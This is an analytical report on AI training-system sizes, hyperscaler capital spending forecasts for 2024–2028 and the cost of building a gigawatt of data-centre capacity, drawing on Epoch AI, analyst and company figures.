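# Can the big cloud companies' capital spending pay for successive AI training systems? 2024 to 2028

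## What a training system is and who pays for it

AI companies train each new model, the program behind a service such as ChatGPT, by running one very large computation on many thousands of specialised chips at once. A training system is the set of chips, at one site or several linked sites, that can work together on one such computation. The largest systems cost billions of dollars. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and, by some counts, Oracle. These companies multiplied their spending on data centres between 2024 and 2026, while each generation of training system cost several times as much as the last.

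AI labs are the companies that train the most capable models. Google and Meta are both labs and hyperscalers, and they train mainly on their own computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude, mostly rent the computers they use.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is one continuous computation, usually lasting months, that produces a model. The chips process large amounts of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total for a run depends on the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimated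 that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Those chips had a combined peak speed of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they averaged about 40% of peak during the run. Chips fall short of peak speed because they wait for one another, repeat work and break down.

Breakdowns matter because the chips work in lockstep, so one failed part can stop them all. Patel and Nishball calculated that in a new cluster of 100,000 chips, with network links that each last five years on average, the first link would fail after about 26 minutes. Labs therefore save copies of the model during training and keep spare servers switched on. Each spare costs as much as a working server but doesn't contribute to training.

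Chips in a training system usually sit close together because they exchange data constantly and longer links cost more. Optical links that reach about 50 metres are fairly cheap. Links of 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost two and a half times as much, and campus-scale links beyond 2 kilometres cost more than ten times as much. A lab can run small experiments on chips rented in different places, but it needs a purpose-built system for its largest run.

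Chip counts are hard to compare across generations. By the figures in Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips performs about eight times as many operations per second as an A100. The industry therefore states the size of an installation in watts. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. For Nvidia's H100, the chip that followed the A100, Patel and Nishball count 700 watts for the chip, about 575 for its share of the server, and about 10% more for storage and network switches, which comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Power is also a better guide to cost than chip count is. *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of data centres, treats the cost of AI hardware per watt as almost the same from one chip to the next.

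Announcements often give total facility power instead, which includes cooling and electrical losses. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak facility power is 1.2 times its IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for others. Crusoe (2025), which is developing a campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, describes a 1.2-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the same eight buildings at 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Both figures are sound, because Crusoe's is total facility power.

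### Fleet, site and training system

Headlines about gigawatts tend to confuse three quantities. A lab's fleet is all the computing capacity it can use, in any location. A site is one data centre campus. A training system is the part of the fleet that can work on a single run, and it may be much smaller than the fleet or a site.

Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. No single site in the world is that large. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of at least six campuses, and the company uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

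Only some of that fleet trains models. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share sale describes computing capacity as one resource shared across all its work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's computing bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That larger share also covers many small experiments, so it sets only a loose upper limit on the size of the largest training system.

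A site's total power does not show how large a training system it holds, because its buildings may not share a network. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have a common hardware owner or operator and are near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres. Crusoe says that each building at Abilene will run up to 50,000 chips on one integrated network. If OpenAI trained within single buildings, its system there would have about 100 MW. If fast links joined all eight buildings, it could have 824 MW.

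A training run can also use more than one site. Google combined chips in several data centres to train its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, written before the first gigawatt site opened, expected training at a single site to remain the norm for about two years, because single sites were growing fast enough. But it noted that training across several linked sites lets a company use spare electricity wherever it finds it.

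### The systems from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, a range that Nesov notes comes from rumours and outside estimates. Each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws a little under a kilowatt, so the whole system would have drawn about 20 MW.

Two years later the leading systems had about 100,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) reported Elon Musk's announcement that his company xAI, now SpaceXAI, had brought one such system, Colossus, online in Memphis after 122 days of work. Patel and Nishball had estimated that a cluster of that size would use about 150 MW, contain more than $4 billion of servers and be able to repeat the GPT-4 run in four days. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company then doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in 92 days, which implies about 300 MW at the same power per chip.

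By late November 2026 the largest sites were around 1 GW. Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 1,037, Abilene at 824, Meta's Prometheus at 676 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 636.

| Year | Installation | Chips | IT power | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 training system | 20,000 to 25,000 A100 | about 20 MW | rumours and outside estimates |
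| 2024 | Colossus at launch | 100,000 H100 | about 150 MW | company's chip count, estimated power |
| 2025 | Colossus after doubling | 200,000 H100 and H200 | about 300 MW | company's chip count, power by proportion |
| 2026 | Abilene (whole site) | about 400,000 Blackwell | 824 MW | company figure for six buildings, estimate for two |
| 2026 | Colossus 2 (whole site) | equal in speed to 1.48 million H100 | 1,246 MW | estimate |

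The 2026 rows describe sites, while the earlier rows describe systems that worked as a single cluster. Comparing them therefore overstates how fast training systems have grown, unless labs use each new site as a single cluster.

The estimates also vary in reliability. Epoch AI infers most site figures from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. It says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. The same ranking put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, behind New Carlisle. The Abilene figure is more reliable because Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, and Epoch AI assumes that the last two match.

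Power has grown more slowly than computing speed because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Abilene has about 40 times the power of the GPT-4 system, but Nesov estimates that it is about 160 times as fast, and Epoch AI more than 250 times. Most of the gap between the two estimates arises because Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations for Abilene, and Abilene's chips perform these twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that Nesov counts for both systems. By Nesov's figures, using all of Abilene for one training run of three and a half months, at 40% of peak speed, would train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 200 times as much as GPT-4 received.

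### The developer, the cloud company and the lab

At Abilene, three parties put up money. Crusoe and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they had raised about $15 billion for it, mostly as debt. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, installs its own chips, and provides the computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the owners, and the owners use the rent to repay their lenders.

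The chips cost more than the buildings. TechSpot reported that Oracle had committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for Abilene, against the $15 billion for the site. Epoch AI estimates that the chips and buildings together cost $31.2 billion, well below the roughly $55 billion total of the two press figures. Neither total is a record of actual spending, because the order reported in 2025 may not match what is on the site in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate assumes a standard cost per gigawatt.

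Anthropic's contracts for Google's chips, called TPUs, follow the same pattern. Epoch AI found about $35 billion of debt behind the purchase of the TPU systems, and separately about $15.2 billion of loans to five companies building 1.43 GW of data centres. Anthropic's promise to pay supports both. Since lenders might doubt a young company's promise, the chip designer Broadcom conditionally backs much of the chip financing in case Anthropic stops paying. Google does something similar for the data centres, where the tenant is Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company.

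The contracts also vary widely in length. Abilene's owners have a 15-year lease over which to recover their money. Anthropic's chip leases last about five years, while some of its power deals last 20, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Chip owners have to recover more money than building owners, and in less time.

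When a lab owns its computers, one company can fill all three roles. Meta, for example, owns Prometheus and uses it for its own models. A lab that rents its computers, such as Anthropic, is close to the opposite case. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

Labs that own their data centres and labs that rent computing are becoming more alike. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) notes that Meta, which owns most of its data centres, now leans heavily on leases to expand. SpaceXAI built Colossus for itself but now rents out computing too. Anthropic has agreements with SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes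 a programme Anthropic has begun, called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases computing equipment instead of buying time on a cloud company's machines. Partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation.

### Four accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash its business generates before capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

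Amortisation spreads an up-front cost over the years in which a company uses the asset. Accountants usually call it depreciation when the asset is physical. Chips that cost $10 billion and have a useful life of five years appear in the accounts as a cost of $2 billion a year. Useful life in the accounts is the number of years over which the company writes the asset off. Economic useful life is the number of years for which the asset earns more than it costs to run, and nobody knows that number when the chips arrive.

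The same chips can appear in two companies' books. Oracle's purchase of chips for Abilene is capex, and what OpenAI pays to use them is a running cost. Adding the two together would count the hardware twice, because the cloud company expects to recover the purchase price from the lab's payments. The cloud company pays first, often with borrowed money, while the lab pays over several years and may depend on investors to do so.

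## What the large cloud companies spend, 2024 to 2028

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $245 billion on capital spending in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. At the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their guidance (forecasts to investors) for 2026 and got $720–740 billion, about three times the 2024 figure.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance | 2027 outlook |
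|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion | about $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | to "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | about $170 billion | growth in the year to June 2027 |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | no dollar figure |
| Four together | about $245 billion | about $410 billion | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion (Fitzgerald) |

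The 2024 and 2025 columns show what the companies reported after each year ended. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its entries are sums of four calendar quarters. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 at $210 billion, or 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That implies about $250 billion for 2024, close to the table's total. The small difference is probably because Fitzgerald counts Amazon's capex more broadly.

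The guidance dates from late October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that he still expected the company to spend $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion in its third-quarter release (Meta, 2026). Alphabet kept its range (TheWrap, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). Microsoft's figure is from Martin (2026), *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*.

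In 2025, guidance given this late in the year came within a few billion dollars of actual spending at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. That October, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, Alphabet $91–93 billion and Meta $70–72 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

The 2026 total also looks reachable. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. The totals for individual companies are harder to reconcile with their third-quarter spending. Alphabet's spending would have to rise from $51 billion in the third quarter to at least $63 billion in the fourth, and Meta's from $35 billion to at least $49 billion. By subtraction, Amazon's would have to fall from $79 billion to about $45–50 billion. Unless Amazon brought forward purchases into the third quarter,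 its $220 billion total for the year looks low.

### Why the totals disagree

Published capex totals for 2026 run from about $720 billion to $1 trillion, mostly because forecasters count different numbers of companies. Fitzgerald counts four. The financial magazine Barron's adds Oracle in an analysis carried by Mint (2026). Those five spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half, for a total of $799 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's adds CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and expects more than $800 billion, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to Barron's five American companies. Its October total, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5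 tln in 2027*, is $957 billion.

TrendForce's total is therefore about $227 billion above the midpoint of the four companies' guidance. Oracle accounts for about $70 billion of that, if the Barron's total is right. The remaining amount, nearly $160 billion, must come from the four Chinese companies and any difference in how TrendForce counts the American companies' spending.

That difference may be large. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) gives some of the company figures behind TrendForce's May forecast. In May, TrendForce expected Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, to spend more than $230 billion, although Amazon as a whole planned to spend $200 billion. Its $190 billion figure for Microsoft matched the company's guidance that spring. If TrendForce kept both numbers in October, they would add about $30 billion to the gap, and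 the Chinese companies would account for about $130 billion.

Leases also make the companies' figures hard to compare. A finance lease covers so much of an asset's life that companies account for it as a purchase on credit, while an operating lease is ordinary rent. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its capex includes finance leases but not operating leases. Meta counts the principal it repays on finance leases. Amazon (2026) calculates free cash flow using its purchases of property and equipment, net of incentives and sale proceeds.

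The choice of measure changes growth rates even more than totals. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion including finance leases and $39.4 billion in cash (Sawalka, 2026, *Can Microsoft Stock Sustain Margins as AI Data Center Spending Climbs?*). A year earlier, the two figures were $34.9 billion and $19.4 billion. Microsoft's spending therefore rose by 30% including finance leases and by 103% in cash.

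Something similar probably inflates TrendForce's growth rate. Its May forecast had Microsoft's spending growing by about 130% to $190 billion in 2026, which implies only about $83 billion in 2025. Microsoft spent $118 billion that year including finance leases. TrendForce seems to have compared a 2026 figure that includes leases with a 2025 figure that excludes them. If it used the same base in October, growth for the nine companies was closer to 90% than to the published 106%.

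Sources give three different figures for Amazon's third-quarter capital spending. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion. *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) gives more than $77 billion for property and equipment, and Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion including finance leases. The lowest figure probably subtracts proceeds from asset sales and incentives.

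Capex guidance can also change without any change in a company's plans. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers a smaller part of a building's life, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which are left out of capex. That change alone lowered the guidance for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that the further cut to $170 billion in October came about because outside companies were late in supplying chips that Microsoft had contracted to use, and that Microsoft expected the spending to follow in the first half of 2027. The delay lowered Microsoft's capex, which suggests that it counts some of these contracts as finance leases. If so, the chips can appear in the owner's capex as well, and a total that includes both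 companies counts them twice.

Some data-centre construction does not appear in the tenant's capex. Meta owns 20% of joint ventures that are building data centres in Louisiana and Texas at an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings. When Meta announced the Louisiana venture in 2025, its finance chief said the construction cost would stay out of capex and Meta's 20% share would appear under other investments. Moody's counts about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that the five American companies have signed but that have not yet started.

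The companies' fiscal years also differ. A forecast of "fiscal 2027" capex covers January to December 2027 for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but July 2026 to June 2027 for Microsoft. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May. When spending grows this fast, starting the year six months earlier or later can change an annual figure by tens of billions of dollars.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

By the end of October, none of the four companies had given a dollar figure for 2027 capital spending, but all the signs pointed to an increase. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Alphabet expects a significant increase and plans to give details with its fourth-quarter results. It has also signed $924 billion of purchase commitments, though these run over several years. Microsoft expects its capital spending to grow in the fiscal year to June 2027, and to speed up in the second half.

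Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined capital spending "seems likely" to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Guidance implies about $215 billion for the last quarter of 2026, or $860 billion a year at that rate, so the average quarter in 2027 would need to be only about 16% higher to reach that total.

| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion | none |
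| Analysts' average, in Mint | the four and Oracle | $799 billion | over $1 trillion | none |
| Moody's, in Key4biz | the five and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | could pass $1 trillion | none |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | the five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | none |

Analysts' consensus forecast for hyperscaler capital spending rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028, according to *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company Vanguard that does not name the companies included. The bank UBS forecasts AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). UBS's total includes smaller cloud companies, but Alphabet, Amazon,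 Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX make up 80% of it.

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is some $400 billion higher than Vanguard's, partly because it covers more companies and partly because it has a faster growth rate. TrendForce expects 60% growth in 2027, and at that rate the five American companies would go from $799 billion to about $1.3 trillion. The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings similarly expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, based on a study of the five and SpaceX reported in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

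Larger numbers in the press usually measure something other than the large cloud companies' capital spending. Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2027, which covers spending worldwide by buyers of every kind. That total includes $957 billion for AI servers, which matches TrendForce's capex total for 2026 only by coincidence.

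In both forecasts, spending growth falls from about 40% in 2027 to less than 10% in 2028. In Vanguard's chart, spending then dips to $1.1 trillion in 2029 and returns to $1.2 trillion in 2030.

### How earlier forecasts did

Analysts have raised their 2027 forecasts by far more than usual. Barron's compared the first consensus estimate for each company's fiscal 2027 with the estimate in August 2026, and the average increase for the five companies was 183%. The average revision over the past decade was 33%.

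| Company | Increase in the consensus estimate for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

Alphabet's estimate rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The original figure was less than Alphabet spent in 2025. Each of the five increases is the largest for that company in at least ten years.

These revisions don't yet show that the earlier forecasts were wrong, since 2027 has not happened. But 2026 is nearly over, and the early forecasts for it were far too low. TrendForce's published growth rates imply that its total for the nine companies started at about $750 billion, rose to $830 billion in May and reached $957 billion in October. The companies also underestimated their own spending. Fitzgerald puts their January guidance at a little over $640 billion, about $90 billion less than in October. Some of the increase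 came from higher equipment prices rather than more equipment. Evertiq attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's original $190 billion to higher component prices.

Some forecasters think the 2027 figures are still too low. Goldman Sachs's American equity strategists called the consensus "likely too conservative", according to Barron's. There is even more reason to doubt the 2028 figures, because analysts have been revising their two-year-ahead forecasts the most. The companies have also said almost nothing about that year. One exception is Amazon, which expects AWS sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would be hard to reconcile with flat spending in 2028, unless equipment bought in 2027 could support most of that year's growth.

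These forecasts were too low during a boom, but later ones may not be. Analysts who add a margin for past mistakes may add it in the year the boom ends. UBS said it would reconsider if revenue growth slowed at the AI labs, use of cloud capacity weakened, more efficient algorithms sharply cut the need for computing, or finance tightened. It thinks delays to selected projects are more likely than a general collapse. The consensus of $1.2 trillion is a reasonable central figure for the largest American companies in 2028, but it could be wrong by several hundred billion dollars in either direction.

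### What the money buys

Most of the spending buys equipment that wears out or goes out of date within a few years. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over about six years. The other 35% went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Technical infrastructure took most of the quarter's $51.4 billion in capital spending, so servers and networking equipment cost Alphabet up to $33 billion. The 60–40 split from a year earlier is not comparable, because Alphabet then grouped networking equipment with buildings.

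Microsoft's spending has moved towards equipment. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, took about half of its capex in the September quarter of 2025, two thirds in the June quarter of 2026 and three quarters in the September quarter of 2026. The 2025 share was lower partly because that quarter included $11.1 billion of finance leases, mostly for large sites. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in July that this mix makes spending easier to cut. If demand weakens, the company can delay the processors, which are the largest cost and have fairly short delivery times, and leave a building partly empty.

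Amazon's capex also pays for things unrelated to cloud computing, including robots and satellites. Fitzgerald gives AWS's share as $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%. If Amazon keeps this share for the whole year and all four companies put 65–75% of their computing budgets into equipment, they will spend about $420–490 billion on servers, networks and storage in 2026. This figure is rough because it applies the proportions of one or two companies in one quarter to all four.

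Not all of that equipment is for AI. Microsoft's short-lived assets include AI chips and general-purpose processors, and it expects general-purpose processors to lead its spending growth in the first half of 2027. Memory and storage prices are one reason. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by running ordinary software, also need general-purpose processors.

Figures labelled "AI capex" do little to separate AI spending from other capital spending. UBS's $1 trillion figure for 2026 implies about $800 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. The first four plan to spend $720–740 billion on all capital projects, including warehouses. Unless SpaceX is spending far more than the remaining $60–80 billion, UBS must be counting nearly all of their capex as AI. Amazon is more careful in its third-quarter release, which attributes the year's $94.8 billion increase in property purchases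 "primarily" to AI but does not describe the whole amount that way.

EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects AI server sales to approach $920 billion in 2027, about 60% of the capex it expects from its nine companies. Other buyers will take some of those servers, so AI servers should make up less than about 60% of the nine companies' capex.

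### How much could go into training systems

A large part of the AI equipment is used for inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests, rather than for training. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) describes training as the main use of AI data centres in early 2026 but forecasts that inference will overtake it by the end of the decade. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all told investors that demand from customers and from their own products exceeded their capacity.

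Nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI labs. The labs make up a larger share of its future contracts. Microsoft had $678 billion of signed business still to deliver, 84% more than a year before, but only 25% more excluding OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $218 billion of the total, or nearly a third. Not all of that money will go to training, because OpenAI also needs computers to run ChatGPT.

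Meta rents out little computing, so nearly all of its capital spending serves its own products. These include the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and Muse, its personal AI agent, which Meta told investors was very expensive to run.

Capex therefore sets a ceiling on what these companies can put into training systems, but they do not set aside part of it for training in advance. In 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described a flexible fleet built across the world for both training and inference, rather than one enormous data centre. In the June quarter of 2026 Microsoft opened 31 data centres on five continents and added about 1 GW of capacity. That averages about 32 MW per data centre, a twentieth of the IT power at its Atlanta site.

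Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, it would install 100,000 chips, the number Colossus had at its launch in 2024, in about 16 days. But those chips go to many customers in many places, and the customers decide how many to use for one training run.

The large cloud companies' capital spending is far above the cost of any one system. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Abilene site, $31.2 billion, is about 4% of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan for 2026. A company can also spread the cost of a very large site over two or three years.

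The ceiling also leaves out some costs. Oracle's capex for Abilene includes the chips but not the buildings. Meta's joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas work in a similar way, so a training system there could cost considerably more than the amount included in Meta's capex.

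## What one gigawatt costs to build

Building and equipping a data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs about $38 billion if the servers are Nvidia's GB200 machines, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most estimates from autumn 2026 are closer to $50 billion. They reflect newer chips and more expensive memory, and some also define a gigawatt differently.

### The cost line by line

Epoch AI modelled a typical site that an American hyperscaler owns, operates and powers from the grid. The site's servers are all GB200 NVL72 racks, cabinets in which 72 Blackwell chips work as one machine. Epoch AI allots $26 billion of the $38 billion to servers and networks and the other $12 billion to the building, land and electricity connection.

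Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost at $8.5 billion, of which servers account for 60%. It counts 24% of the equipment's purchase price toward each year's cost, so the servers must cost about $21 billion to buy, which leaves about $5 billion for networks. Epoch AI also lists the building ahead of networks among the three largest yearly costs. If that order reflects size, the building costs at least $9 billion, because the model counts only 13% of its price each year.

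| Part | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | about $21 billion | as many GB200 racks as the IT power can run, at prices from the research firm SemiAnalysis |
| Networks | about $5 billion | everything in the cluster except servers, also from SemiAnalysis |
| Building, including power and cooling equipment | $9 billion or more | average construction cost in major American markets, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling |
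| Substations, outside cables and land | $3 billion or less | a utility's substation sizes, and the land per megawatt at 18 large sites |
| Total | $38 billion | |

The server price may be a little high. Abilene has about 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per chip, so 1 GW would run about 485,000 Blackwell chips in 6,700 racks. The server price therefore works out to about $3.2 million per rack. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the hardware for nearly 2,200 racks at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.6 million each. At that price, the servers would cost $17 billion and the whole site about $34 billion.

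Epoch AI's figure for the building cost is probably too low by now. It comes from an index by the project management company Turner & Townsend, and because Epoch AI published its model in May, it probably used the previous edition. The 2026 edition reports a 13% rise in American construction costs, which would add a little over $1 billion. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* gives the new benchmarks for a typical 60 MW project as $10.51 per watt in Dallas and $15.01 in Silicon Valley. Turner & Townsend's head of data centres in North America expects costs to rise another 6–10% over the next year.

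In September 2026 the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield put the average cost of developing a modern site from scratch in the United States and Canada at $17.6 million per megawatt without chips, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). That would be $17.6 billion per gigawatt, about 50% more than Epoch AI's $12 billion. The consultancy also found that the price of land with available power in the main American markets had risen 51% in a year. This has little effect on the total, because land, substations and cables together make up less than a tenth of it.

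### What counts as a gigawatt

Besides IT power and facility power, Epoch AI distinguishes server power and chip power, which counts the AI chips alone. IT power is about 1.14 times server power and 1.74 times chip power.

These ratios show that Epoch AI's estimate has hardly changed, although it seems to have fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A gigawatt of server power needs 1.14 GW of IT power, which would cost $43 billion at the 2026 rate. Both versions also come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

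The investment firm Bernstein's late-2025 estimate is higher than Epoch AI's when both are stated per gigawatt of IT power, although its headline figure is lower. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports Bernstein's total as $35 billion per gigawatt for GB200 racks, or $5.9 million per rack, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure. Bernstein allows $1.3 billion a year for electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, which is the cost of running 1 GW all year with nothing added for cooling, so the gigawatt must be the facility's total draw. At the hyperscalers' ratio of 1.2 between total and IT power, Bernstein's figure is about $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

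The remaining $4 billion difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from infrastructure, since Bernstein's hardware is slightly cheaper. Bernstein puts about 6% of the total into generators and turbines, while Epoch AI assumes a site that needs no power plant of its own. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection have to pay for a power plant.

Estimates also differ because they cover different things. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives hyperscalers' costs as $45–55 billion per gigawatt, but also cites $10–20 million per megawatt for "AI-optimized" data centres. The second range equals only $10–20 billion per gigawatt, so it must cover the buildings without the computers.

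Bloomberg's estimate of about $30 billion for a 1 GW site near Abilene includes computers. Exame lists $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical systems, $1.66 billion for cooling and $2.79 billion as a reserve for overruns. Bloomberg's total is the lowest recent one, even though it used the upper end of its sources' ranges. Its server cost matches ChinaTalk's price for GB200 racks, which suggests that the estimate leaves out the latest price rises.

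### Newer chips cost more per gigawatt but less per calculation

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in 2026. Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, put the cost of a 1 GW Vera Rubin data centre at up to $47 billion, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Liu counted 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Bernstein has the same rack price, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, and Liu's electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year matches Bernstein's 2025 figure. Liu was probably repeating Bernstein's calculation, so the two figures count as one estimate. If so, Liu's gigawatt is facility power, and a gigawatt of IT power with Vera Rubin costs about $56 billion.

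Because the two estimates share a method, they give a fairly clean comparison between generations.

| Per gigawatt of facility power | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | about 5,900 | 3,557 |
| Computing hardware per rack | $3.4 million | $9.1 million |
| All computing hardware | $20 billion | $32 billion |
| Everything else | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $35 billion | $47 billion |
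| Total per AI chip | about $82,000 | about $184,000 |

All of the $12 billion increase is in the hardware. A Vera Rubin rack draws much more power, so a site of the same size holds 40% fewer racks, but each one costs 2.7 times as much.

A Vera Rubin site therefore costs about 2.2 times as much per chip as a GB200 site, so it is better value if each chip does more than 2.2 times as much work. Nvidia advertises Rubin as about three and a half times as fast as Blackwell in training. If that holds in practice, a Vera Rubin site costs about a third less per unit of computation, even though it costs a third more per gigawatt. With $100 billion, a company could build about 2.4 GW of IT power with GB200 racks or 1.8 GW with Vera Rubin, and at the advertised speed the Vera Rubin site would do over 50% more computation.

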